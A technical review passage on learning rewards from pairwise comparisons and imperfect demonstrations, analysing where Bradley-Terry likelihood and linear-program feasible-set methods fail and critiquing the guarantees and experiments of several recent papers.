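The usual alternative is to fit a Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood. Kim and colleagues construct a problem with one state and three actions where this fails. The evaluator always answers correctly, and the true order is $a_3$, then $a_2$, then $a_1$. Most queries compare $a_1$ with $a_2$, a few compare $a_2$ with $a_3$, and none compare $a_1$ with $a_3$. The learner maximises the likelihood over reward vectors that sum to zero and have length at most $B=1$.

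With 95 queries of the first kind and 5 of the second, it maximises

$$95\log\frac{e^{\theta_2}}{e^{\theta_1}+e^{\theta_2}}+5\log\frac{e^{\theta_3}}{e^{\theta_2}+e^{\theta_3}}.$$

The solution is approximately $\theta=(-0.76,\,0.64,\,0.13)$. The learner picks $a_2$, even though the evaluator preferred $a_3$ in all five direct comparisons.

A result in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains this. When no reward in the class reproduces the true preference probabilities, maximum likelihood approaches the closest fit in Kullback–Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Here the evaluator's probabilities are 0 and 1, which would require infinite reward differences. The length limit forces a compromise, and the learner uses most of the permitted length to separate $a_1$ from $a_2$.

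Pessimism does not help here. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the likelihood estimate. The penalty is at least as large for $a_3$ as for $a_2$, because $a_3$ appears in fewer comparisons, so the learner still picks $a_2$. The paper also lets the user measure uncertainty relative to a reference, and suggests using the most common features in the data. That reference would be $a_2$, which would then have no penalty.

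The linear program needs only one comparison between $a_2$ and $a_3$. With any positive margin $\epsilon_r$, every reward in its set ranks $a_3$ above $a_2$ and $a_2$ above $a_1$. Kim and colleagues also allow $\epsilon_r=0$, but the set then includes the zero reward, which doesn't rank the actions.

The failure of maximum likelihood depends on three features of the example:

- The evaluator makes no mistakes. If the answers followed a Bradley-Terry model whose rewards satisfied the length limit, the estimate would converge to the true rewards despite the unequal counts.
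- The reward vector has a length limit. Solving the optimality conditions shows that the learner picks $a_2$ when the ratio of the two query counts exceeds $1+e^{\sqrt{1.5}\,B}$. This is 4.4 for $B=1$ but about 460 for $B=5$.
- The query counts are very unequal. With equal counts, the learner gets the order right for any $B$.

Kim and colleagues prove the failure for ratios above $2e^3\approx40$, but it also occurs at much smaller ratios. A user could avoid the failure in this example by raising $B$, although the guarantees for likelihood methods get much worse as $B$ grows.

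### Mistaken answers

Now suppose that the evaluator does follow the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards one unit apart. They then give the wrong answer about 27% of the time, and ten answers to the same query all agree only about 4% of the time. Two contradictory answers with a margin of $\delta$ require

$$r(a_3)-r(a_2)\ge\delta\quad\text{and}\quad r(a_2)-r(a_3)\ge\delta.$$

Adding the two constraints gives $0\ge2\delta$, so no reward satisfies both when $\delta>0$. When $\delta=0$, the two actions must have equal rewards, however many times the evaluator preferred $a_3$. A likelihood method would instead use the proportion of answers favoring each action.

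Even careful answers can contradict each other. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people's preferences can form cycles, with A over B, B over C and C over A, when different attributes dominate different comparisons. Adding the three constraints gives $0\ge3\delta$, which is impossible for a positive margin $\delta$. A strict margin therefore assumes that all the answers come from a single reward, even though the linear program does not assume a particular preference model.

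A positive slack restores feasibility, but it loosens every comparison, including the correct ones. If the evaluator misjudges a pair whose true rewards differ by $g$, the set contains the true reward only when $\epsilon_r\ge g$. In the two-state example, the true reward gives "move, stay" a total of 0.5 and "stay, stay" a total of 0, so one wrong answer about this pair means $\epsilon_r$ must be at least 0.5. No two-step trajectories from state 1 differ by more than 0.5 in true reward, so the set now also contains the negative of the true reward, even if every other answer is correct. More data can make this worse, because an evaluator who errs at random will eventually misjudge some pair with a large difference.

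A better remedy gives each comparison its own slack and minimises the sum:

$$\min_{r,\,\xi}\;\sum_n\xi_n\quad\text{subject to}\quad r^\top(\psi_{\tau^{n,+}}-\psi_{\tau^{n,-}})\ge\delta-\xi_n,\quad\xi_n\ge0,\quad-1\le r\le1.$$

This is still a linear program, with one extra variable per comparison. If the evaluator answers one query many times, the solution follows the majority. But it sets the difference to exactly $\delta$ whether the majority is 60% or 90%, so it ignores the size of the majority, which a likelihood method would use. The margin must also be small enough for all the correct answers to fit within the bounds on the reward. In the bandit with $\delta=2$, the 95 comparisons use up the whole range from −1 to 1, and the solution is $(-1,1,1)$, with $a_2$ and $a_3$ tied.

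*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a linear program with a margin of 0.0001 when preferences are noiseless, and a Bradley-Terry likelihood when they are noisy. In the noiseless case, a new pair of trajectories is worth asking about only if some rewards in the current set rank one trajectory higher and some rank the other higher. Two linear programs are enough to check this. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) also uses each answer to shrink a polytope of weights on chosen reward terms, and returns the weights consistent with all the answers.

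### The evaluators in the experiments

Kim and colleagues tested comparisons on the random processes from the previous section, where the two actions earn 1 and 0.9. The query trajectories came from a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random.

In the experiments with comparisons alone, the evaluator always preferred the trajectory with the higher true reward. The linear program required a margin of 0.01 and returned an arbitrary member of the feasible set. Its error fell quickly as the number of comparisons grew, and more slowly for Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic likelihood method. This supports the claim that the linear program does well with a noise-free evaluator, the case that suits it best. An evaluator who sometimes erred could have made the strict margin infeasible.

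The runs that combined comparisons with demonstrations used two other evaluators. The discrete one followed the Bradley-Terry model. Because the two actions have similar rewards, two random 20-step trajectories typically differ by about 0.2 in total reward, and this evaluator picked the better one only about 54% of the time. The continuous evaluator reported a strength drawn uniformly between zero and 0.2 times the true difference, so it never favoured the wrong trajectory.

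Adding discrete comparisons reduced the error, and adding continuous ones reduced it further. Kim and colleagues attribute the second improvement to stricter constraints. But the continuous evaluator also made no mistakes, and these runs used a duality-gap tolerance ten times larger, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of knowing how strong a preference is.

### What the data guarantee about new comparisons

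Let $r$ be a reward in the preference polyhedron, based on $N_q$ independent comparisons. Theorem 4.1 of Kim and colleagues states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chance that $r$ violates a new comparison from the same source by more than $\epsilon_r$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N_q}\ln\frac1\delta}.$$

With 1,000 comparisons and $\delta=0.05$, this is 3.9%. The theorem places almost no restriction on how the evaluator's answers depend on the rewards. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to the number of violations. Since the data contain none, the true violation rate is probably low.

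One of the theorem's two weaknesses is that the zero reward satisfies every possible comparison whenever $\epsilon_r$ is positive, so a reward can have a low violation rate without being informative.

The other is that the proof treats the reward as fixed in advance, although the learner fits it to the data. This also affects the theorem on demonstrations. Suppose the evaluator tosses a coin for every answer, and the learner has ten comparisons whose vectors $\psi_{\tau^+}-\psi_{\tau^-}$ are linearly independent. Some reward then satisfies all ten with a strict margin, whatever the answers were. The theorem on comparisons would bound that reward's violation rate by 39% with 95% confidence, but the true rate is at least 50% because no reward can predict a coin toss.

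A correct statement must hold for every reward in the set at once. De Farias and Van Roy's formula for constraint sampling, from the section on the linear program and its dual, gives the number of comparisons after which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every reward that satisfies the recorded comparisons violates at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of new ones. The number of variables in the formula is $|S||A|$, or $k$ with $k$ reward features. For the 20 state-action pairs in the experiment and $\epsilon=\delta=0.05$, the formula requires about 9,100 comparisons, whereas Theorem 4.1 would require only 600.

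Fewer comparisons are enough if the bound only has to cover one reward, chosen as the unique solution of a convex program. This is the setting of the scenario approach, a theory of optimisation with sampled constraints that *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) applies to control. With $k$ variables, the violation rate exceeds $\epsilon$ with probability at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{N_q}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N_q-i}.$$

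For $k=20$ and the same $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, that takes roughly 550 comparisons. *On the computational complexity and generalization properties* (2014) points out that any upper bound on the number of support constraints can replace the number of variables. Support constraints are the ones whose removal would change the solution, and there may be far fewer of them than variables.

### Guarantees on the policy

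The policy can be poor even if the bound on violations is correct. The learned reward may rank nearly all random trajectories correctly and still misrank the best one, which a random policy might produce once in a million attempts. Likelihood methods can bound the policy's loss, but they assume a preference model.

Zhu and colleagues assume that rewards are linear in $k$ known features and that the evaluator follows the Bradley-Terry model. With $n$ comparisons that cover the features of the optimal policy, their pessimistic method has a loss of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, and no method can improve on this rate in general. Maximum likelihood without pessimism has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every $n>1$ on one bandit with four actions, even though the preference model is correct.

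Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to general reward classes. They keep every reward whose likelihood is close to the maximum, and choose the policy with the best worst case over this set $\mathcal C$:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\min_{r\in\mathcal C}\Big\{J_r(\pi)-\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(\tau)]\Big\}.$$

They subtract the reward of a reference distribution $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ because comparisons reveal only differences. If the transition probabilities are known and the reward class contains the true reward, the loss relative to a target policy is of order

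$$C\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the reward class and $C$ measures how well the data cover the target policy relative to the reference.

The preference curve gives the probability of a preference as a function of the reward difference, and the factor $\kappa$ is one over its smallest slope. For the Bradley-Terry model, $\kappa=2+e^R+e^{-R}$ if total rewards differ by at most $R$. This is about 5 for $R=1$ and 22,000 for $R=10$, so the same guarantee takes about 19 million times as many comparisons at $R=10$. A noise-free evaluator's curve is a step with zero slope on both sides, so $\kappa$ is infinite and the guarantee gives no finite bound, as in the three-action bandit.

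Learning from comparisons also requires stronger coverage than learning from recorded rewards. If a policy takes each of its actions twice as often as they appear in the data, its density ratio at each of 20 steps may be 2, but its ratio for whole trajectories can reach $2^{20}$, about a million. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues prove that bounding the per-step ratio is not enough, because on some problems the loss then stays above a positive constant however many comparisons there are, even when the total reward is a sum of per-step rewards. The coefficient $C$ can be much smaller than the worst case when the reward class is simple, such as the class of linear rewards.

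The worst-case optimisation is computationally hard in general, but it would be easy in a small problem with known transitions if the rewards were restricted to the preference polyhedron. The occupancy measures also form a polyhedron, so the max-min problem would reduce to a single linear program, as the apprenticeship game did. This would address a gap in Kim and colleagues' method, which lets the reward of an action that never appears in a comparison take any value up to 1.

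Later methods for offline preferences mostly change how the learner finds the policy. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still fits the reward by maximum likelihood with a given preference curve. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) adapts a pessimistic method for recorded trajectory totals by replacing only the loss that fits the reward.

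### When the preference curve is unknown

A middle course is to assume that preferences depend on the reward difference through some increasing curve, but to let the data determine its shape. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, does this for language models. The goal is the policy with the highest average reward among those that stay close to a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If closeness means Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

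$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\lambda(x)$$

for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. In a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, $\lambda(x)$ cancels, and the unknown curve absorbs the factor $\beta$. So each candidate policy gives every comparison a single score, the difference between two log-ratios.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used training method, converts this score to a probability with the Bradley-Terry curve. Kallus proposes three alternatives. The first finds the best-fitting increasing curve for each candidate policy. The second estimates the curve by regressing the answers on the scores. The third ranks comparisons against each other without estimating a curve. For simple policy classes, the second and third have an error of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, but the ranking method's error can shrink much more slowly for richer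 classes.

In simulations with ten actions and 1,000 comparisons, all the methods did well when the Bradley-Terry curve was correct. DPO got worse as the true curve departed from it, and so did the ranking method, because its practical version uses a logistic loss. The regression method was the best throughout. The error rates for these methods rely on the assumption that the curve has a positive slope everywhere, which again excludes an evaluator who never errs.

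Which pairs people compare may matter as much as the curve. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a connectivity coefficient, which is low if two rewards can agree on the recorded comparisons and still differ elsewhere. For the three-action bandit, the coefficient is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of a matrix built from the query frequencies. It falls from 0.5 when the two pairs are compared equally often to 0.07 when one is compared 95 times and the other 5.

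Linear reward models were also trained on features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, and all were tested on UltraFeedback. The test labels came from another reward model, not from people. The margin is the size of the learned reward differences.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
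| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity emphasise safety, whereas the test set covers general instructions. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from the effects of other differences between them, and PKU-SafeRLHF has the lowest connectivity but not the lowest accuracy.

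A flexible curve still does not help when evaluators disagree about what is good. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the different types of evaluator in a mixed group, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) handles this problem as the linear program handles an unidentified reward, by describing the whole set of possibilities. For example, if 30% of answers prefer A to B, at most 30% of the evaluators can rank A first. Such bounds limit which populations could have produced the data, and the method then chooses a policy that represents the groups in proportion to their size.

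## Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

The feasible reward set is defined for an optimal demonstrator. In practice, demonstrations often come from several people of uneven skill, perhaps none of them optimal. A learner that treats them all as optimal will infer a reward under which their mistakes are optimal. To do better, it needs some information about how good each demonstrator is.

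### Ranked demonstrations

One option is to rank the demonstrations. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which fits a neural-network reward to demonstrations ranked by quality, using the Bradley-Terry likelihood. If a feature becomes more common from the worst demonstration to the best, its reward tends to be high, and a planner can then pursue that feature further than any demonstrator did. On eight Atari games, the best of three training runs beat the best demonstration in seven but scored zero in the eighth, Hero. On a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairwise rankings.

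D-REX, introduced in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), does not need a human ranking. It clones the demonstrator, runs the cloned policy with increasing amounts of random noise, and ranks the noisier runs lower. D-REX outperformed the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, but it is not offline because it runs the noisy policies in the environment.

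They also prove that the learned policy beats the demonstrator if the demonstrator's return falls short of the optimum by more than $2e/(1-\gamma)$ plus a term for imperfect planning, where $e$ bounds the error in the learned reward in any state. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $e=0.01$, this guarantee requires a shortfall of more than 2 plus the planning term. A ranking also poorly describes specialists who are equally skilled at different things.

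### Bounds relative to an optimal expert

A bound on each demonstrator's loss does not require an order. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep one optimal expert and add others. For each added expert $i$, the analyst knows a number $\xi_i$ such that the expert's return is at most $\xi_i$ below the optimum from every starting state. With feasible rewards written as $r=M^\top v-\zeta$, as before, an expert's loss is the slack $\zeta$ weighted by how often the expert incurs it, so the bound is a linear constraint:

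$$\sum_{s,a}d_i(s,a)\,\zeta(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)\,\xi_i.$$

A bound on expert $i$'s suboptimality limits how bad an action can be if that expert takes it and the optimal expert avoids it. In one example, the optimal expert and a second expert choose different actions in one state and behave identically afterwards. The optimal expert's action must have at least as high a reward as the other action, and a bound of 0.5 adds that the difference is at most 0.5. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound removes a quarter of the feasible set.

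The analyst can sometimes derive $\xi_i$ without knowing the reward. If expert $i$ is optimal for a discount factor $\gamma'$ instead of $\gamma$, then $\xi_i=2|\gamma-\gamma'|/((1-\gamma)(1-\gamma'))$ is a valid bound. For $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is about 1.8 when $\gamma'=0.89$. When $\gamma'=0.8$ it is 10, which is the largest possible return, so the bound is useless.

Upper bounds on an expert's loss never exclude a degenerate reward, because every policy has zero loss under it. A positive lower bound on an expert's loss does exclude it. Poiani and colleagues show that lower bounds are also linear when an optimal expert is available, because that expert's return is the best possible. Without an optimal expert, the best return is a maximum over policies, and a lower bound on the loss is no longer a convex constraint.

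The extra experts do not reduce the amount of data needed, and may increase it if they rarely take some actions. The algorithm samples from a simulator, and Poiani and colleagues leave the offline problem open.

### Declared bounds without an optimal expert

In May 2026, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues dropped the optimal expert. Each demonstrator $k$ has an occupancy measure $d_k$ and a declared bound $\epsilon_k$ on their loss per step. Rewards are nonnegative and add up to 1, which fixes the scale of the bounds. Write

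$$\ell(r,d)=\max_{d'}r^\top d'-r^\top d$$

for the loss of $d$ under $r$, where $d'$ ranges over all occupancy measures. Each demonstrator has a set of rewards with $\ell(r,d_k)\le\epsilon_k$, and the joint feasible set is the intersection of these sets.

As with a single demonstrator, the bound for demonstrator $k$ holds exactly when some $v_k$ has $M^\top v_k\ge r$ and $(1-\gamma)\mu_0^\top v_k-r^\top d_k\le\epsilon_k$. This seems to require a separate value function for each demonstrator. But the optimal value function for $r$, which has the lowest primal objective, depends only on the reward and the dynamics. If any $v_k$ meets the condition for demonstrator $k$, the optimal value function does too. One shared $v$ is therefore enough:

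$$M^\top v\ge r,\qquad (1-\gamma)\mu_0^\top v-r^\top d_k\le\epsilon_k\quad\text{for every }k.$$

Conversely, by weak duality, any such $v$ keeps every demonstrator's loss within its bound. With 400 states, 5 actions and 20 demonstrators, the joint program has 2,020 of these inequalities, whereas a separate value function for each demonstrator would require 40,020. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues again choose the feasible reward with the largest gap to a baseline policy, here measured from the average demonstrator.

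### When another demonstrator helps

Suppose each episode consists of one of two equally likely questions, with a right and a wrong answer to each, and ends after the answer ($\gamma=0$). The true reward is 1/2 for each right answer. Demonstrator A gets only the first question right and B only the second. In the order (right 1, wrong 1, right 2, wrong 2),

$$d_A=(\tfrac12,0,0,\tfrac12),\qquad d_B=(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0),\qquad d^*=(\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12,0).$$

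Each demonstrator has a loss of 1/4.

Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the feasible set can't grow. It shrinks exactly when some reward in the set gives the new demonstrator a loss above their declared bound. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check. If earlier demonstrators visit $z$ state-action pairs and the new one spends a share $\alpha$ of the time at other pairs, the set shrinks whenever the new demonstrator's bound is below $\alpha/z$. This is because the earlier demonstrators are all optimal under the reward that equals $1/z$ at every pair they visit and 0 elsewhere, while the new demonstrator's loss under it is $\alpha/z$, which exceeds the bound.

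If B joins A, then $z=2$ and $\alpha=1$, and B's bound of 1/4 is below the threshold of 1/2. The condition is hard to meet in large problems. If the earlier demonstrators visit 400 pairs and the new one spends 10% of its time on other pairs, its bound has to be below 0.00025.

### Recovery from a near-optimal mixture

The aim is a set that contains only rewards under which $d^*$, the occupancy measure of the true optimal policy, is optimal. The mismatch is the largest loss of $d^*$ under any reward in the set. For any nonnegative weights $\lambda_k$ that add up to 1, it is at most

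$$\Big\|\sum_k\lambda_kd_k-d^*\Big\|_1+\sum_k\lambda_k\epsilon_k.$$

The proof starts from a fixed reward, for which the loss is the best possible reward minus a linear function of $d$. The loss of a mixture is therefore the average of its members' losses, which is at most the average bound. Replacing the mixture with $d^*$ changes the reward by at most the distance between them, because no reward exceeds 1.

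Mixing helps less than the formula suggests. Frequencies are never negative, so the time that demonstrators spend on actions the optimal policy avoids can't cancel out when the frequencies are averaged. The even mixture of A and B is at a distance of 1 from $d^*$, the same as A or B alone. When the optimal policy is deterministic, a mixture can be close to it only if at least one demonstrator rarely departs from it.

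### Recovery from coverage

Another theorem is intended for data without a near-optimal demonstrator. The mismatch is at most $\delta$ if, for every reward $\tilde r$ under which $d^*$ loses more than $\delta$, there are a demonstrator $k$ and a reward $r'$ that makes $d^*$ optimal such that

$$(\tilde r-r')^\top(d^*-d_k)>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\epsilon_k-\delta\le\ell(r',d_k)\le\epsilon_k.$$

Under these conditions, the demonstrator's loss exceeds the declared bound, which excludes $\tilde r$:

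$$\ell(\tilde r,d_k)=\ell(\tilde r,d^*)+\tilde r^\top(d^*-d_k)>\delta+r'^\top(d^*-d_k)\ge\delta+(\epsilon_k-\delta)=\epsilon_k.$$

The declared bounds must therefore be nearly tight. The loss of $d^*$ is only guaranteed to contribute $\delta$ to the total, so the demonstrator's shortfall relative to $d^*$ must account for nearly all of $\epsilon_k$. If the bound is much looser, a bad reward can still satisfy it.

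However, no dataset meets these conditions for small $\delta$, a problem the paper does not mention. Let $\tilde r$ be positive at one pair that the optimal policy never visits and zero elsewhere. Then the total reward under $\tilde r$ is zero for $d^*$ and at least zero for every demonstrator, so $\tilde r^\top(d^*-d_k)\le0$ for every $k$. Since $d^*$ is optimal under $r'$, $r'^\top(d^*-d_k)\ge0$, and the strict inequality fails. The theorem therefore cannot give a $\delta$ below the highest frequency with which any policy can visit such a pair. In the two-state example, a policy can stay in state 1 forever, so $\delta$ is at least 1, which is also the largest possible loss.

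A and B show that a better proof would not remove the difficulty. Together they give every possible answer, and their bounds of 1/4 are exactly tight. Yet the reversed reward $(0,\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12)$, which rewards wrong answers, also gives each of them a loss of 1/4, so it stays in the set.

### Tight, loose and false bounds

A baseline policy that always answers wrongly can resolve this. Maximising the gap then favours right answers, and the declared bounds determine how much each question counts. The table shows what happens when A and B declare the same bound.

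| Declared bound | Selected reward |
|---|---|
| 0.25 (tight) | (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), the true reward |
| 0.5 (too large) | $(p,0,1-p,0)$ for any $p$ between 0 and 1 |
| 0.2 (too small) | for example (0.45, 0.05, 0.45, 0.05) |

With the loose bound, the learner may conclude that only one question matters. The bound of 0.2 excludes the true reward, but a mixture of the true reward and a constant still satisfies it and ranks all policies correctly. Bounds that are wrong by different factors do more harm. If B declares 0.05 and A declares 0.25, the selected reward is only 0.1 higher for a right answer than for a wrong one on the first question, but 0.5 higher on the second.

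An analyst who declares a false bound gets no warning, because the program always has a solution: every demonstrator has zero loss under a constant reward. The guarantee for mixtures improves as the declared bounds fall, even if they become false, because its proof does not require them to be true. It limits only the loss of $d^*$ under the rewards that satisfy the declared bounds, and the true reward may not be among them.

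When the bounds are unknown, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with mild values and lowering them while monitoring constraint violations and performance on validation data. Checking performance requires an independent measure of good behaviour, which the learner lacked to begin with.

### Where likelihood methods fail

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that two kinds of likelihood method can still have a constant error on data where the mixture guarantee is arbitrarily good.

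The maximum-entropy example has one state and two actions. A good demonstrator takes the right action with probability $1-\eta$ and declares a bound of $\eta$. Several bad ones always take the wrong action and declare a bound of 1. The good demonstrator's constraint limits any advantage of the wrong action to $\eta/(1-\eta)$, however many bad demonstrators there are. The maximum-entropy model multiplies demonstrator $k$'s action values by a factor $\beta_k$, fixed in advance. With enough of the bad ones, its fitted reward favours the wrong action by almost the maximum of 1. Three bad demonstrators are enough for an advantage of at least 0.9 if every $\beta_k$ is 1, and 26 are enough if $\beta_k$ is 5 for the good demonstrator and 0.5 for the bad ones.

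The counterexample for ranking methods has three actions. One demonstrator is optimal, two nearly always take the second-best action, and a fourth takes the worst action and ranks below the other three. The data include no comparisons between the optimal demonstrator and the two who favor the second-best action. Maximizing the Bradley-Terry likelihood then puts all the reward on the second-best action, because that action appears in more comparisons. But T-REX normally uses every pair in a ranked list, and adding the two missing comparisons moves all the reward to the best action. The counterexample therefore shows a problem with incomplete rankings.

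### The grid-world test

The first experiment uses a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that can shorten the route. Each demonstrator takes the best route that uses only the portals they know, and supplies 100 trajectories of 40 steps. In one version, demonstrator $k$ knows the first $k$ portals, so the last demonstrator is optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knows only one portal, and no two know the same one. The table gives the loss of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

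| Demonstrators | Method | $K=1$ | $K=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| increasingly skilled | feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| increasingly skilled | maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| one portal each | feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| one portal each | maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

With $K=1$ the two versions pose the same problem, so the difference between 0.428 and 0.389 gives an idea of the noise. Combining specialists improves the result by far more than this difference.

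The coverage theorem can't explain this improvement, although Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues attribute it to the theorem. An agent can go to a central cell and stay there by repeatedly trying to enter a portal where there is none. The discounted frequency of that state-action pair, averaged over starting cells, is about 0.6, so the theorem's $\delta$ must be at least about 0.6.

The experiment also evaluates one selected reward, whereas the theorems concern the worst reward in the set. The selection rule may therefore account for much of the result. All demonstrators, including the optimal one, had a declared bound of 0.1, so the experiment did not use differences in their skill. A constant reward would get a perfect score of zero on this measure, so a low score alone does not show that the reward is informative.

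### The penalised loss and the language-model test

For large problems, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues train networks for $r$ and $v$ by minimising

$$-r^\top(\bar d-d_{\text{base}})+\frac{\lambda_1}{K}\sum_k\big[(1-\gamma)\mu_0^\top v-r^\top\hat d_k-\epsilon_k\big]_+^2+\lambda_2\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[v(s')]-v(s)\big]_+^2\Big],$$

where $\bar d$ is the average of the estimated occupancy measures $\hat d_k$. Squared hinge penalties replace the constraints, so some violation can remain, and the Bellman term covers only recorded pairs. Unlike the exact program, the problem is not convex in the network parameters, and a solution does not certify that every demonstrator's loss is within its bound.

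The language-model experiment uses a shorter version. Let $A=r+\gamma Pv-v$, which is the negative of the slack. The flow constraint gives $r^\top d=(1-\gamma)\mu_0^\top v+A^\top d$ for every occupancy measure, so the exact conditions become $A\le0$ and $-A^\top d_k\le\epsilon_k$, and the objective becomes $A^\top(\bar d-d_{\text{base}})$. This version needs only one network, for $A$, but it also drops the limits on the reward. Where the baseline takes an action that no demonstrator takes, lowering $A$ keeps improving the objective without violating any constraint, so the loss has no minimum. In practice, $A$ stays finite only because training stops.

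The experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on arithmetic questions that take one to five calls to tools such as add and divide. There were five tools. Each demonstrator named one tool correctly and wrote a placeholder for the other four, while the baseline wrote the placeholder for every call. After training, the model scored the correct answer and a version with one wrong tool name. Over 10 runs, it scored the correct answer higher 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, below the 50% expected from random scores.

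The baseline gives the new method an advantage here too. If the tools are equally common, the average of the five demonstrators makes the correct call a fifth of the time, while the baseline never does. The objective therefore favours correct calls over placeholders even without the declared bounds. The maximum-entropy model learned only from the demonstrators' answers, in which placeholders outnumber correct calls by about four to one. Most of the difference between the methods already appeared with a single demonstrator, so intersecting several sets can't have caused it.

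### Estimating skill from the data

Other methods estimate how skilled the demonstrators are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) adds two quantities per demonstrator to the maximum-entropy model, one for a bias in the reward they pursue and one for the randomness of their actions.

In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) model each demonstrator's data as a mixture of optimal and suboptimal behaviour, where the optimal share $\alpha_i$ is unknown. They train a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each state-action pair, and use it to estimate how likely the pair is to be optimal. The policy then learns online with a reward based on these estimates. In simulated control tasks, the method worked about as well as training on only the optimal part of the data, even when every $\alpha_i$ was between 0.05 and 0.15.

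The model assumes that all demonstrators share the same suboptimal behaviour, which rules out specialists like A and B. It also has a version of the reversed-reward problem, because swapping the labels "optimal" and "suboptimal" explains the data equally well. Pan and colleagues resolve this by asking an expert to label at least one state-action pair.
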